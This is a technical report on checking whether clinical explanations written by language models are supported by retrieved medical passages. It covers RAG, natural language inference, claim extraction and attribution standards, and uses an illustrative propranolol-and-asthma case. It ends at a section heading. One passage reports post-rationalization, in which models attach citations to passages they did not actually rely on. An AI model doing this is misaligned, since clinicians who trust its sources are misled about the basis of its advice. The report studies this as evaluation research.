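# Judging whether clinical explanations written by language models are supported by retrieved medical knowledge

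## What is being checked, and against what

A clinical explanation is the text a large language model writes to give reasons for a diagnosis, a prediction or a treatment recommendation. Many medical systems now supply the model with passages, such as guideline sections or abstracts of papers, before it answers. To judge whether the passages support the explanation, a checker splits the explanation into single checkable statements, called claims, and compares each claim with the passages.

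The comparison has four possible results. A claim is attributable if the passages fully support it, extrapolated if it builds on a passage but goes beyond what the passage supports, contradicted if it conflicts with a passage, and unattributed if no passage addresses it. These labels combine and refine several published schemes, and no single paper appears to use all four names.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

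Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with retrieved passages. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version in three stages. First, someone chooses the documents, and software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Second, when a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors (typically by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors) and adds the best few to the prompt. Third, the model writes its answer from the question and the passages.

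RAG is appealing in medicine because guidelines and drug information keep changing after a model is trained. A hospital can replace an old guideline in the document collection without retraining the model, and it can choose which sources are available to the model.

Retrieved passages are not always relevant, however. Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one or more statements that a correct answer had to contain. Overall, 22% of the passages were relevant, and for the exam-style questions 15% were. These figures come from one retrieval system and one set of sources, but they show why a checker cannot treat the presence of passages as evidence of support, since a model may have 16 passages in its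 prompt and none that bear on its claim.

"Retrieved knowledge" also varies. Kim and colleagues searched PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), clinical guidelines, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a collection of clinical review articles. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review of 157 health care studies, found public sources in 119 of them and private institutional sources in 27. In 27 studies, the system retrieved or organized its evidence through a knowledge graph, a network of concepts linked by relations. The smallest unit of such a graph is a triple, which consists of two concepts and the relation between them. Romanov and Shivade give an example from a standard medical terminology in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), where the relation "is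 a" connects diabetes to disorders of the endocrine system.

The form of a source limits what it can support. A guideline section usually includes conditions and exceptions. An abstract reports what happened to the people in one study. A triple that links a drug to a disease by the relation "treats" doesn't include the dose, the population or the quality of the evidence, so it supports much less than the guideline sentence it may have been extracted from.

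The scoping review counted 21 systems that also retrieve from the patient's own record. Patient facts are statements about the individual case, such as the patient's age or a previous diagnosis. A checker compares them with the record or the question, because a guideline cannot confirm that a particular patient has asthma.

### Why clinicians want reasons they can trace

If a recommendation has no visible basis, a clinician can only accept it or start over. Kim and colleagues point out that health professionals routinely consult authoritative sources when a case is uncertain or the stakes are high, because they have to account for the decision afterward.

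US regulation includes a version of the same idea. Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), advises developers to identify the underlying sources in plain language, for example a practice guideline with its date or version. It also recommends letting the user see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria.

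This criterion stems from a concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. It does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time for a review.

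Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomized trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. The other group received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

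In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 72% of doctors and 59% of nurses wanted to see citations and sources, although the company sells clinical reference products and so has an interest in that result. Developers have responded with various designs. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a randomized evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that cites references inline and previews the source text. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of fact-by-fact checking in cancer care.

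However, more trust is a gain only when the recommendation deserves it. A reference may not support the sentence it is attached to, and a reader in a hurry will probably not open it. Even an honest explanation can present sourced material and the model's own inference in the same tone. Sun and Sun (2026) describe speculative inferences that come to resemble facts from the patient's chart. They also found that disagreement leads to verification work, which shifts effort from clinical reasoning to auditing sources. They recommend, among other things, that interfaces keep retrieved evidence separate from inference. Labeling each claim by its support is one way to do that.

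### Three questions behind the word "faithful"

Researchers often call an explanation "faithful", but they mean different things by it. They can mean that a claim is true, that the retrieved passages support it, or that the model relied on those passages to produce it. The same claim can meet some of these criteria and not others.

Research on automatic summaries distinguished early on between whether a statement is true and whether the source supports it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election, but one system's summary correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination, because the added year is factual but not faithful to the article. They were willing to accept such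 additions where they improved the summary. In their human evaluation, however, more than 90% of the additions that could not be inferred from the article were wrong. That figure comes from the summarizers of 2020, so it is weak evidence about current models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of summaries of cancer research, makes the same distinction and counts even a correct statement as unfaithful if the source lacks it.

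A claim can also be fully supported and still false if the retrieved passage is wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer "can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved context." In medicine, the most likely cause is an outdated guideline, and an explanation that repeats its advice will pass a check against the retrieved passages.

Some definitions combine support from medical knowledge in general with support from a particular source. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) counts a medical system as unfaithful if it generates content "not supported by existing knowledge, reference, or data." Existing knowledge is everything medicine has established, whereas a reference may be a single document. A well-known fact that the document omits would be supported by existing knowledge but not by the reference, so two people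 could apply the definition in good faith to the same explanation and report different error rates.

Work on RAG tends to be stricter. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a widely known toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, defines an answer as faithful to the retrieved context if its claims "can be inferred from the context." The scoping review of health care studies uses a similar standard. It counts a study as evaluating grounding or faithfulness only if someone compared the output with the retrieved evidence, so studies that measured correctness solely against an outside answer key do not count. By that definition, only 41 of the 157 studies (26%) had evaluated grounding or faithfulness.

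Reliance is a separate question, about how the model produced the text. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a study of medical reasoning, define faithfulness as how truthfully a model's explanation reflects its internal reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two senses of the word. In older work on text generation, it meant that the input supports the output, while in work on reasoning, it means that the explanation matches the process behind the prediction. Readers of both literatures have to check which sense each paper uses.

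Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, even if the document itself is wrong. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might take "Berlin" from a retrieved document, or it might already have the answer from training and attach the document afterward. The sentence and citation would be the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second behavior post-rationalization.

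Comparing the two texts cannot distinguish these models. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the passages and running the model again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) did this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and found that models do cite passages they had not used. A good result on the other questions does not settle this one either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct and complete even though the reasons the model gives played no part in producing it.

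The rest of this report covers support, which is the easiest of the three to check. A checker needs only the claim and the passages, and does not need access to the model or have to judge the state of medical science. For the same reason, a support check cannot show whether a claim is medically correct or reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. When NLI is used to check an explanation, a retrieved passage is the premise and a claim from the explanation is the hypothesis.

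The labels are easiest to grasp from the instructions behind the datasets. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Romanov and Shivade later adapted the procedure to medicine. Their clinicians started from sentences in the medical histories of real, de-identified patients. The instructions included these examples:

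| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |
| Patient has type II diabetes | Patient suffers from a chronic condition | Entailment |
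| Patient has type II diabetes | Patient has hypertension | Neutral |
| Patient has type II diabetes | The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications. | Contradiction |

A hypothesis labeled neutral may still be true. Many people with diabetes have hypertension, but the premise gives no grounds for concluding that this patient does.

Entailment in this sense is also looser than logical proof. Bowman and colleagues told workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world, and Romanov and Shivade allowed medical knowledge and common sense. In one of Romanov and Shivade's pairs, the premise is that ALT, AST and lactate were raised, and the hypothesis is that the patient has abnormal liver function tests. The pair is labelled entailment, but only a reader who knows that ALT and AST are liver enzymes can see why. One of the main disputes in judging support is how much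 such knowledge a checker may add.

Even experts disagree about whether one statement entails another. In a pilot round, Romanov and Shivade had one clinician label the pairs another had written. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One clinician would consider what generally holds, while the other thought of an exception, such as the patient lying or being pregnant. Bowman and colleagues found a similar pattern in everyday language. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label, at 0.60 on a related scale, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

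Contradiction has its own difficulty, because two texts can conflict only if they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat that sank in the Pacific and another about a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. They solved this by tying both sentences to a single scene, and Romanov and Shivade tied theirs to a single patient. A guideline passage, however, describes a population, while the claim may describe one person, so the checker has to work out whether that person belongs to the population before any label makes sense.

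The three labels are also rather coarse for clinical use. A claim that goes further than a passage supports and a claim on a subject no passage mentions would both count as neutral, although a clinician would want to handle them differently.

### A running example

The following case was composed for illustration. The passages are not quotations from any guideline, and nobody should treat a patient by them.

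A 58-year-old man with asthma has new hypertension, and the question is whether to give him propranolol. The system retrieves two passages:

- P1: "Non-selective beta blockers can provoke bronchospasm and should be avoided in people with asthma."
- P2: "First-line drugs for hypertension are thiazide-type diuretics, ACE inhibitors, ARBs and calcium-channel blockers."

The model advises against propranolol, and its explanation makes five claims:

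- c1: Drugs that block both kinds of beta receptor can narrow the airways in asthma.
- c2: Propranolol is a poor choice for this man.
- c3: Nobody with asthma should take any beta blocker.
- c4: ACE inhibitors are reserved for patients in whom first-line drugs have failed.
- c5: Amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily.

Some pharmacology that does not appear in P1 or P2 helps in reading them. Beta receptors respond to adrenaline. One kind is found mainly in the heart, and another relaxes the muscle around the airways. Non-selective beta blockers, such as propranolol, act on both kinds, while selective ones act mainly on the kind in the heart. Bronchospasm is a sudden tightening of the airways. ACE inhibitors and ARBs (angiotensin receptor blockers) lower blood pressure by interfering with the hormone angiotensin, and amlodipine is a calcium-channel blocker.

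The warning in P1 is realistic, since the FDA's guidance mentions software that alerts a clinician that a patient with asthma should not get a non-selective beta blocker. The man's age, asthma and new hypertension are patient facts, which here come from the question. The five claims are not labeled yet because the labels depend on how strictly the checker defines support.

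## Splitting an explanation into claims

The five claims in the running example were already separate, but a model writes in paragraphs. In the propranolol case it might write, "Propranolol can provoke bronchospasm in asthma, so amlodipine, usually started at 5 mg daily, is a better choice." P1 supports the warning if the checker can use the fact that propranolol is non-selective, and P2 lists calcium-channel blockers, such as amlodipine, among the first-line drugs. Neither passage gives a dose. If the checker gives the whole sentence one label, it has to accept or reject the supported warning and the unsupported dose together.

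Sentences that mix supported and unsupported information are common. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that they made up 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT, which averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence.

### Atomic facts

FActScore measures how much of a long text a trusted source supports. It splits the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information, an idea that comes from earlier methods of scoring summaries. Min and colleagues rejected two ways of scoring whole sentences instead. A label for partial support is subjective, so annotators may disagree about when to use it. Requiring support for every part of a sentence avoids that problem, but a mostly correct text can then score zero, just like a mostly wrong one.

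FActScore (2023) tested three systems on writing biographies of 183 people. One set of annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a language model's draft, and another set checked each relevant fact against Wikipedia. A text's score is the fraction of its atomic facts that the source supports, and a system's score is the average over its texts. InstructGPT scored 42% and ChatGPT 58%. PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, scored 71%, so retrieval helped but more than a quarter of the facts still lacked support.

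The method suits retrieved passages because it measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues stated these assumptions openly, and chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting them. Clinical explanations do not, because guidelines conflict with one another, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date, and Romanov and Shivade's clinicians could not always agree on what a one-line premise entailed.

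Researchers also rarely define "atomic" rigorously, according to *Molecular Facts* (2024), which cites a comparison in which different methods produced from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. Medical prompts vary just as much. One in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) splits a sentence about a dense consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) in the left lower lobe into five facts, one of which is that the consolidation is in a lobe. The annotation guide in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses much larger units. It treats "Metformin is first-line therapy for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) as one claim, and calls for a split only when the sentence also gives the drug's effect on blood sugar. Larger units are usually better for comparison with guidelines, because they are closer in size to the statements in guidelines. The choice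 also affects the score, because a sentence split into five claims counts five times.

### From sentences to claims

The extractor, the program that splits an explanation into claims, is usually a language model with a long prompt. It first has to select what is worth checking. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer criticized FActScore and similar metrics for assuming that every claim can be verified. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims may penalize a model unfairly. Medical answers contain plenty of unverifiable material, including reassurance, disclaimers and offers of further help.

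The extractor then splits what remains into claims. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about recovery from wrist surgery, which mentions the usual time off from physically demanding jobs "such as massage therapy". The split produces two claims, one about the time off and one that massage therapy is a demanding job, and only the first needs a medical source.

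Each claim must also make sense on its own. "It is usually started at 5 mg daily" can't be checked until the extractor replaces "it" with "amlodipine". Researchers call this decontextualization, and it is easy to overdo. *DnDScore* (2024) explains that added context makes a claim less atomic, so the judge can no longer tell which part to verify. If the extractor writes "Amlodipine, a calcium-channel blocker and so a first-line drug for hypertension, is usually started at 5 mg daily", P2 supports everything except the dose, and a lenient judge may mark the whole sentence as supported. DnDScore therefore gives the judge both versions, the short claim to verify and the longer one as context.

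Finally, splitting has to preserve the wording that affects a claim's meaning. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires a claim to keep enough information to rule out any inconsistency with the original. The prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) includes a specific instruction to keep negation and uncertainty. A passage may support "can cause bronchospasm" but not "causes bronchospasm", so dropping the word "can" during extraction can change the claim's label.

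### Lost conditions

Medical advice often has the form "avoid X in patients with Y unless Z". Suppose the model had written, "Avoid beta blockers in people with asthma unless a specialist recommends a selective one." An extractor that cuts the sentence at "unless" produces "People with asthma should avoid beta blockers." This claim is close to c3 and goes further than P1, whose warning covers only non-selective drugs. The checker would therefore record a blanket ban that came from the extractor, not the model.

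Dropping a condition can also hide an error. If a model wrote that ACE inhibitors are first-line drugs for hypertension in pregnancy, the advice would be dangerous, because these drugs can harm the fetus. Without "in pregnancy", the claim would match P2 and be judged supported.

Huang and colleagues traced errors of this kind to FActScore having been built for biographies, which consist largely of plain statements about one person. Medical answers are full of conditions, commands and advice. In one example, an answer explained that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew them better. GPT-4o-mini, using FActScore's prompt, split this into three claims: "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two claims present the condition as fact, and the third omits it.

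Their list of errors also includes commands such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain", which the extractor has to rephrase because they are hard to compare with a literature that consists of statements. Redundant claims are another error, since they make the same information count more than once. Omitted claims are the hardest to notice because nothing in the output shows that they are missing.

MedScore deals with these errors mainly through a new prompt. The prompt describes each error and how to avoid it, and includes eight worked examples that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers corrected by hand. MedScore also gives the extractor the surrounding text with each sentence to split. Huang and colleagues compared the method with three others on two sets of answers. For the first set, a language model expanded verified doctors' replies to 300 questions on a Reddit forum into chatbot-style answers.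 Members of the public wrote the second set on Yahoo! Answers.

MedScore extracted up to three times as many valid claims as the existing methods. It produced fewer invalid claims than FActScore and covered more of each answer than VeriScore, which extracted far fewer claims than the other systems. Core filters out duplicate and unfaithful claims after extraction, so it cannot restore a condition that a claim has lost. The Yahoo! answers are the fairer test of MedScore because the researchers developed their prompt on the Reddit set. The published version, by Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026), reports that the method also works outside medicine without further tuning. In both versions, the final score varied considerably with the extraction method, so scores are hard to compare unless the same extractor produced the claims.

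It is less clear how often a good extractor still fails. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 randomly chosen segments. Eleven of them (9%) had problems, most often a slight shift in meaning, and none had an invented or missing claim. Correcting the faulty splits and rescoring the segments changed scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120. An error could still matter in a single explanation, for example if the claim whose meaning shifted is a contraindication.

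### Patient facts and medical claims

An extractor also has to sort claims by the kind of source that could confirm them. If "The man has asthma" is compared with P1 and P2, it will be marked unattributed, and the explanation will look less well supported than it is.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this sorting in its extraction prompt, which assigns every claim one of four types. Only claims of the first two types are then compared with outside evidence. The examples here come from the propranolol case.

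| Type | What it covers | Example | Compared with medical sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | What a condition is, what causes it, what a finding means | Asthma makes the airways prone to tightening. | Yes |
| Management | What to do, including drugs, doses and monitoring | Amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily. | Yes |
| Context | Anything specific to this patient or conversation | The man is 58. | No |
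| Meta | Disclaimers, pleasantries, generic advice to see a clinician | Please discuss this with your doctor. | No |

Other schemes divide the medical claims more finely. *MedProbeBench* (2026), for instance, sorts the claims in guidelines into seven types, including separate types for mechanisms and prognosis. For checking support, however, the most important distinction is between claims about medicine in general and claims about the individual case.

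Many sentences combine general medical knowledge with facts about one patient. Claim c2, "Propranolol is a poor choice for this man", is about one patient, but the reason for it is general. Farrow and colleagues tell the extractor to rewrite such claims in general form. For example, "Keep this 80-year-old NPO until stroke risk is cleared", where NPO means nothing by mouth, becomes a statement about any patient with a suspected TIA, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Under the same rule, c2 becomes "Propranolol is a poor choice for people with asthma", which a checker can compare with P1. Checking whether this man has asthma is a separate step that requires his record.

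Rewriting can remove relevant details about the patient, since the extractor decides which to keep. In the stroke example, it drops the patient's age. If age changed the advice, the general claim could pass even though the advice was wrong for this patient. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives each statement two labels, one for whether it is correct in general and one for whether it is correct for the patient in question. The two labels differed for 124 of 2,524 statements (4.9%), mostly in answers about detailed patient cases. Annotators agreed less on the patient-specific label (kappa 0.47) than on the general one (0.66).

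Some tasks instead require selecting claims about the individual patient. *DischargeBench* (2026) evaluates AI systems that explain a hospital discharge to the patient, and it uses a prompt to extract only claims about that patient's care. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* compares each fact with the patient's notes rather than with medical literature.

Sorting and splitting can both lose the claim that matters. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in medical answers, their evaluator identified the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases, so roughly one in nine errors were never compared with evidence.

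### What happens to "therefore"

Some claims in an explanation are reasons for others. *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) makes this structure explicit for diagnosis. Nine physicians annotated 511 notes from a database of hospital records, and three senior experts verified their work. In each note, the physicians marked the observations that led to the diagnosis, 8.5 on average. They linked each observation to a diagnosis and wrote a rationale, the medical reason the observation supports that diagnosis. An explanation in DiReCT is therefore a set of triples, each containing an observation, a rationale and a diagnosis.

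The parts of a triple need different evidence. The patient's record can confirm the observation, which is a fact about the patient, while a guideline can support the rationale, which is a general medical claim. The diagnosis depends on both, and on whether the observation is a case of what the rationale describes.

Wang and colleagues score the parts together. They first match the model's observations with the physicians' and divide the number in common by the number that appear in either set. A matched observation counts as explained only if its rationale and diagnosis match too. Suppose the physicians marked eight observations and the model six, with five in common. The two sets contain nine different observations, so the model scores 5/9 for observations. If the rationale and diagnosis also match for three of the five, the explanation scores 3/5 among the shared observations and 3/9 overall.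 These metrics compare the model with physicians, not with retrieved passages, but the model loses credit when it uses a correct observation for the wrong reason.

Checking claims one by one removes that penalty. An extractor might split "An ACE inhibitor is the right choice because he has asthma" into "ACE inhibitors are a first-line choice for hypertension", which P2 supports, and "The man has asthma", which the record confirms. Both claims pass, even though neither passage gives asthma as a reason to prefer an ACE inhibitor. The error was in the word "because", which the extractor dropped.

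Iqbal and colleagues tested whether models detect false statements better when they judge larger units. They took 5,755 atomic claims that physicians had already labeled true or false, drawn from 276 medical answers, and grouped them by hand into 2,524 "snippets" that keep related clauses together. Models then judged the atomic claims and the snippets from their own knowledge, so the experiment tested correctness, not support from retrieved passages. The researchers measured F1 on false statements, which combines the share of false statements a model catches with the share of the statements it flags that are false (1 is perfect). With GPT-5.4 as the judge, F1 rose from 0.304 for atomic claims to 0.387 for snippets on causal and conditional chains, and from 0.391 to 0.442 on conclusions grouped with their premises.

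Part of the gain could have come from clearer wording, since the annotators also rewrote each snippet to stand alone. To test this, Iqbal and colleagues rewrote the atoms in the same way without grouping them. For the statements that belonged together, rewriting alone produced about a quarter of the gain, so most of it came from the grouping.

Larger units are not always better, though. When software extracted atoms and then clustered them, four of the six judges did worse than with the atoms alone. Grouping can also hide a false statement among true ones, the problem atomic facts were meant to solve, and Iqbal and colleagues deliberately kept such statements separate. For a clinical explanation, a reasonable compromise is to check the atomic claims and then check each "because" or "therefore" as a separate claim, with its premises attached. In the ACE inhibitor example, the extra claim would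 be "Asthma is a reason to choose an ACE inhibitor for hypertension", which neither P1 nor P2 supports.

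## What makes a claim attributable

Once an explanation is split into separate claims, the checker needs a rule for deciding when a passage supports one. The best-known rule is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (circulated from 2021, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2023). Under AIS, a statement s is attributable to a source if a reader would agree that "According to the source, s."

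### The "according to" test

In the running example, "According to P1, non-selective beta blockers can provoke bronchospasm" passes. "According to P2, amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily" fails because P2 contains no doses, even though 5 mg is a normal starting dose. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) count it as an advantage that raters don't have to judge whether a claim is true, which is very hard for all but the simplest claims.

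A reader also has to know what s means before applying the test. Rashkin and colleagues therefore require s to make sense as a complete statement when read in context. Bohnet and colleagues give the example of the answer "230 million years ago", which is a complete statement only when read with the question of when the first dinosaurs lived. The date can matter too, because "The current guideline recommends a lower target" may mean something different in 2026 than it did in 2019.

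Human annotators follow the same order. They first decide whether they can interpret the statement, then whether the source supports all the information in it. A statement they cannot interpret is not attributable, regardless of the source.

Bohnet and colleagues applied the standard to attributed question answering, in which a system returns a short answer and a pointer to one paragraph of Wikipedia. They trained raters on the two AIS questions and took the majority view of five raters for each of 1,000 answers. The best basic system, which retrieved paragraphs before answering, gave attributable answers 65.5% of the time but matched the reference answers only 41.1% of the time. Another system, which answered from memory and looked for a paragraph afterward, matched the reference answers more often (49.5%) but gave fewer attributable answers (55.6%). Some mismatches occurred because a good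 answer was worded differently or the reference answer was out of date, so exact matching understates how often both systems were right.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, put the idea in a more general form. Let c be a claim, p a source from some collection D, and v an evaluator, meaning a person or program that scores how well p supports c. The source counts as an attribution for the claim if

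v(c, p) ≥ α,

where α is a cutoff chosen in advance. AIS is the version in which v is a reader applying the "according to" test.

The formula shows that AIS leaves the scorer to decide how much the reader may already know, whether p can be more than one passage, what belongs in D, and whether details about the patient are included with the claim. Each decision can change the label given to the same explanation.

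### How much the reader may already know

Claim c2 is that propranolol is a poor choice for this man, but P1 does not mention propranolol. A reader gets from the passage to the claim in four steps:

1. People with asthma should avoid non-selective beta blockers (P1).
2. Propranolol is a non-selective beta blocker (in neither passage).
3. The man has asthma (the question).
4. Therefore, this man should avoid propranolol.

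Step 2 is a bridging premise, which is unstated background knowledge that connects a passage to a claim. If the checker is allowed to supply it, c2 is attributable; otherwise c2 is extrapolated, because it builds on P1 but names a drug that P1 does not.

Some published instructions would rule the premise out. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. One of its prompts forbids the judge, the model that assigns the labels, to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". *Med-V1* (2026) describes a small model that checks biomedical claims against articles and scores support from −2 (strong contradiction) to 2 (strong agreement). Its prompt requires a score of 0 if the article's subjects, interventions or measurements differ from the claim's. Read literally, this rule could give c2 a 0, since P1 is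 about a class of drugs and c2 is about one drug.

The case for allowing textbook knowledge is that medical sources are written for people who have it. Guidelines often give a rule for a class of drugs and leave clinicians to apply it to a particular drug. *MedCite* (2025), which studies citations in medical answers, uses the example claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. A paper may report only that patients had raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and a reader needs medical training to connect that finding to the claim. A checker without that knowledge would give a correct application of a guideline the same label as a real overstatement, and clinicians would soon ignore the label.

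Deciding how much background knowledge the checker may supply is difficult. Suppose c2 had been about timolol eye drops, which doctors prescribe for glaucoma. The checker would need to know that timolol is non-selective and that enough of an eye drop reaches the bloodstream to affect the airways. Pharmacology textbooks cover both points, but the second is an empirical finding, and an explanation that depends on it should probably cite a source for it. The answer also depends on the reader, since a pharmacist might supply both premises without noticing. *ExpertQA* (2023) had specialists in 32 fields check the claims and evidence in answers to their own questions, so the reader has the relevant knowledge. However, *MedCite* warns that even experts' annotations can vary in a field like medicine.

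The argument against allowing textbook knowledge is that nobody can see what the checker added. Suppose a claim says this man must avoid bisoprolol, and the checker wrongly remembers bisoprolol as non-selective. P1 would seem to support the claim, although bisoprolol is selective and P1 does not cover it. A judge model would take the missing premise from its training, but one of the main reasons for using retrieval is to rely less on what models remember. The judge model may also have the right knowledge and fail to use it when judging entailment, as *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found.

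This objection is much weaker if the checker writes the premise down and looks it up. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how that could work. Its collection of about 40,000 documents has three tiers: guidelines and regulatory safety documents, then professional consensus statements, then current textbooks and validated hospital procedures. The benchmark links each medical claim in its scoring criteria to a particular span of source text. With a collection like that, the checker could treat "Propranolol is a non-selective beta blocker" as another claim and find a source for it. This requires an extra search for every premise, which seems worthwhile when the claim is about a drug.

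In Jacovi and colleagues' tests, a stricter prompt led judge models to accept fewer ungrounded responses but reject more grounded ones. They compared several judge prompts on about 400 responses that people had labeled. Two of the prompts were nearly the same, except that one included instructions to be very strict and to avoid nontrivial world knowledge. With the strict prompt, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the responses that were not grounded in the document, compared with 53% with the other prompt. It also wrongly rejected 17% of the grounded responses, compared with 12%. The two other judge models shifted in the same directions. The benchmark excludes questions that need expert knowledge, and its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same questions. Many sound medical claims need a bridging premise, so a strict judge would probably reject more of them.

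Even a strict checker has to know what words mean. Claim c1 is that drugs that block both kinds of beta receptor can narrow the airways in asthma, while P1 uses the terms "non-selective" and "bronchospasm". Someone who understands those terms needs no further facts, so c1 is attributable on either view. A checker can fairly consistently distinguish knowing what "non-selective" means from knowing which drugs are non-selective, although vocabulary and fact can overlap. A medical dictionary, for example, might well define propranolol as a non-selective beta blocker.

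### One passage or several

The claim "For hypertension in someone with asthma, a calcium-channel blocker is a better first choice than a non-selective beta blocker" is attributable if the checker may combine P1 and P2. P1 gives the reason to avoid the beta blocker, and P2 lists calcium-channel blockers among the first-line drugs. Neither passage compares the two drug classes, so the claim is extrapolated if a single passage has to support it.

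Bohnet and colleagues' systems could point to only one paragraph, which keeps the raters' work simple. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, also judge one reference at a time. When a sentence from the search engine they studied had two references, they split it into two test items, one for each reference. They describe the single-reference check as a basic unit for building up more complicated cases. That works for a sentence that combines two separate facts, but a comparison can't be divided in the same way. If each reference covers only one side of the comparison, both would fail, and the checker would record two errors in a well-supported claim.

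Other methods allow several passages to support a claim together. In Xu, Qi and colleagues' *CiteEval* (2025), the formula for AIS joins all the passages cited for a sentence into a single premise. Jacovi and colleagues let the judge combine several excerpts from a single document. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has a panel of judge models vote separately on whether two documents jointly support a claim, so the result shows when support depends on the combination.

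Keeping that information is useful because combining sources can produce a conclusion that nobody has tested. Suppose one passage reports that a new drug lowers blood pressure, and another reports that lower blood pressure means fewer strokes. Together they make it plausible that the drug prevents strokes, but they don't entail it. The evidence on strokes may come from trials of other drugs, and the new drug might have a harmful effect that cancels the benefit. The claim is therefore extrapolated, even when the checker is allowed to use both passages.

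The passages also have to concern the same kind of patient. Guideline advice for adults and a dose from a trial in children do not together support a claim about the dose for adults. *Med-V1*'s rule about mismatched subjects compares an article with a claim, but a checker could reasonably apply it between passages too.

### Quote, passage or everything retrieved

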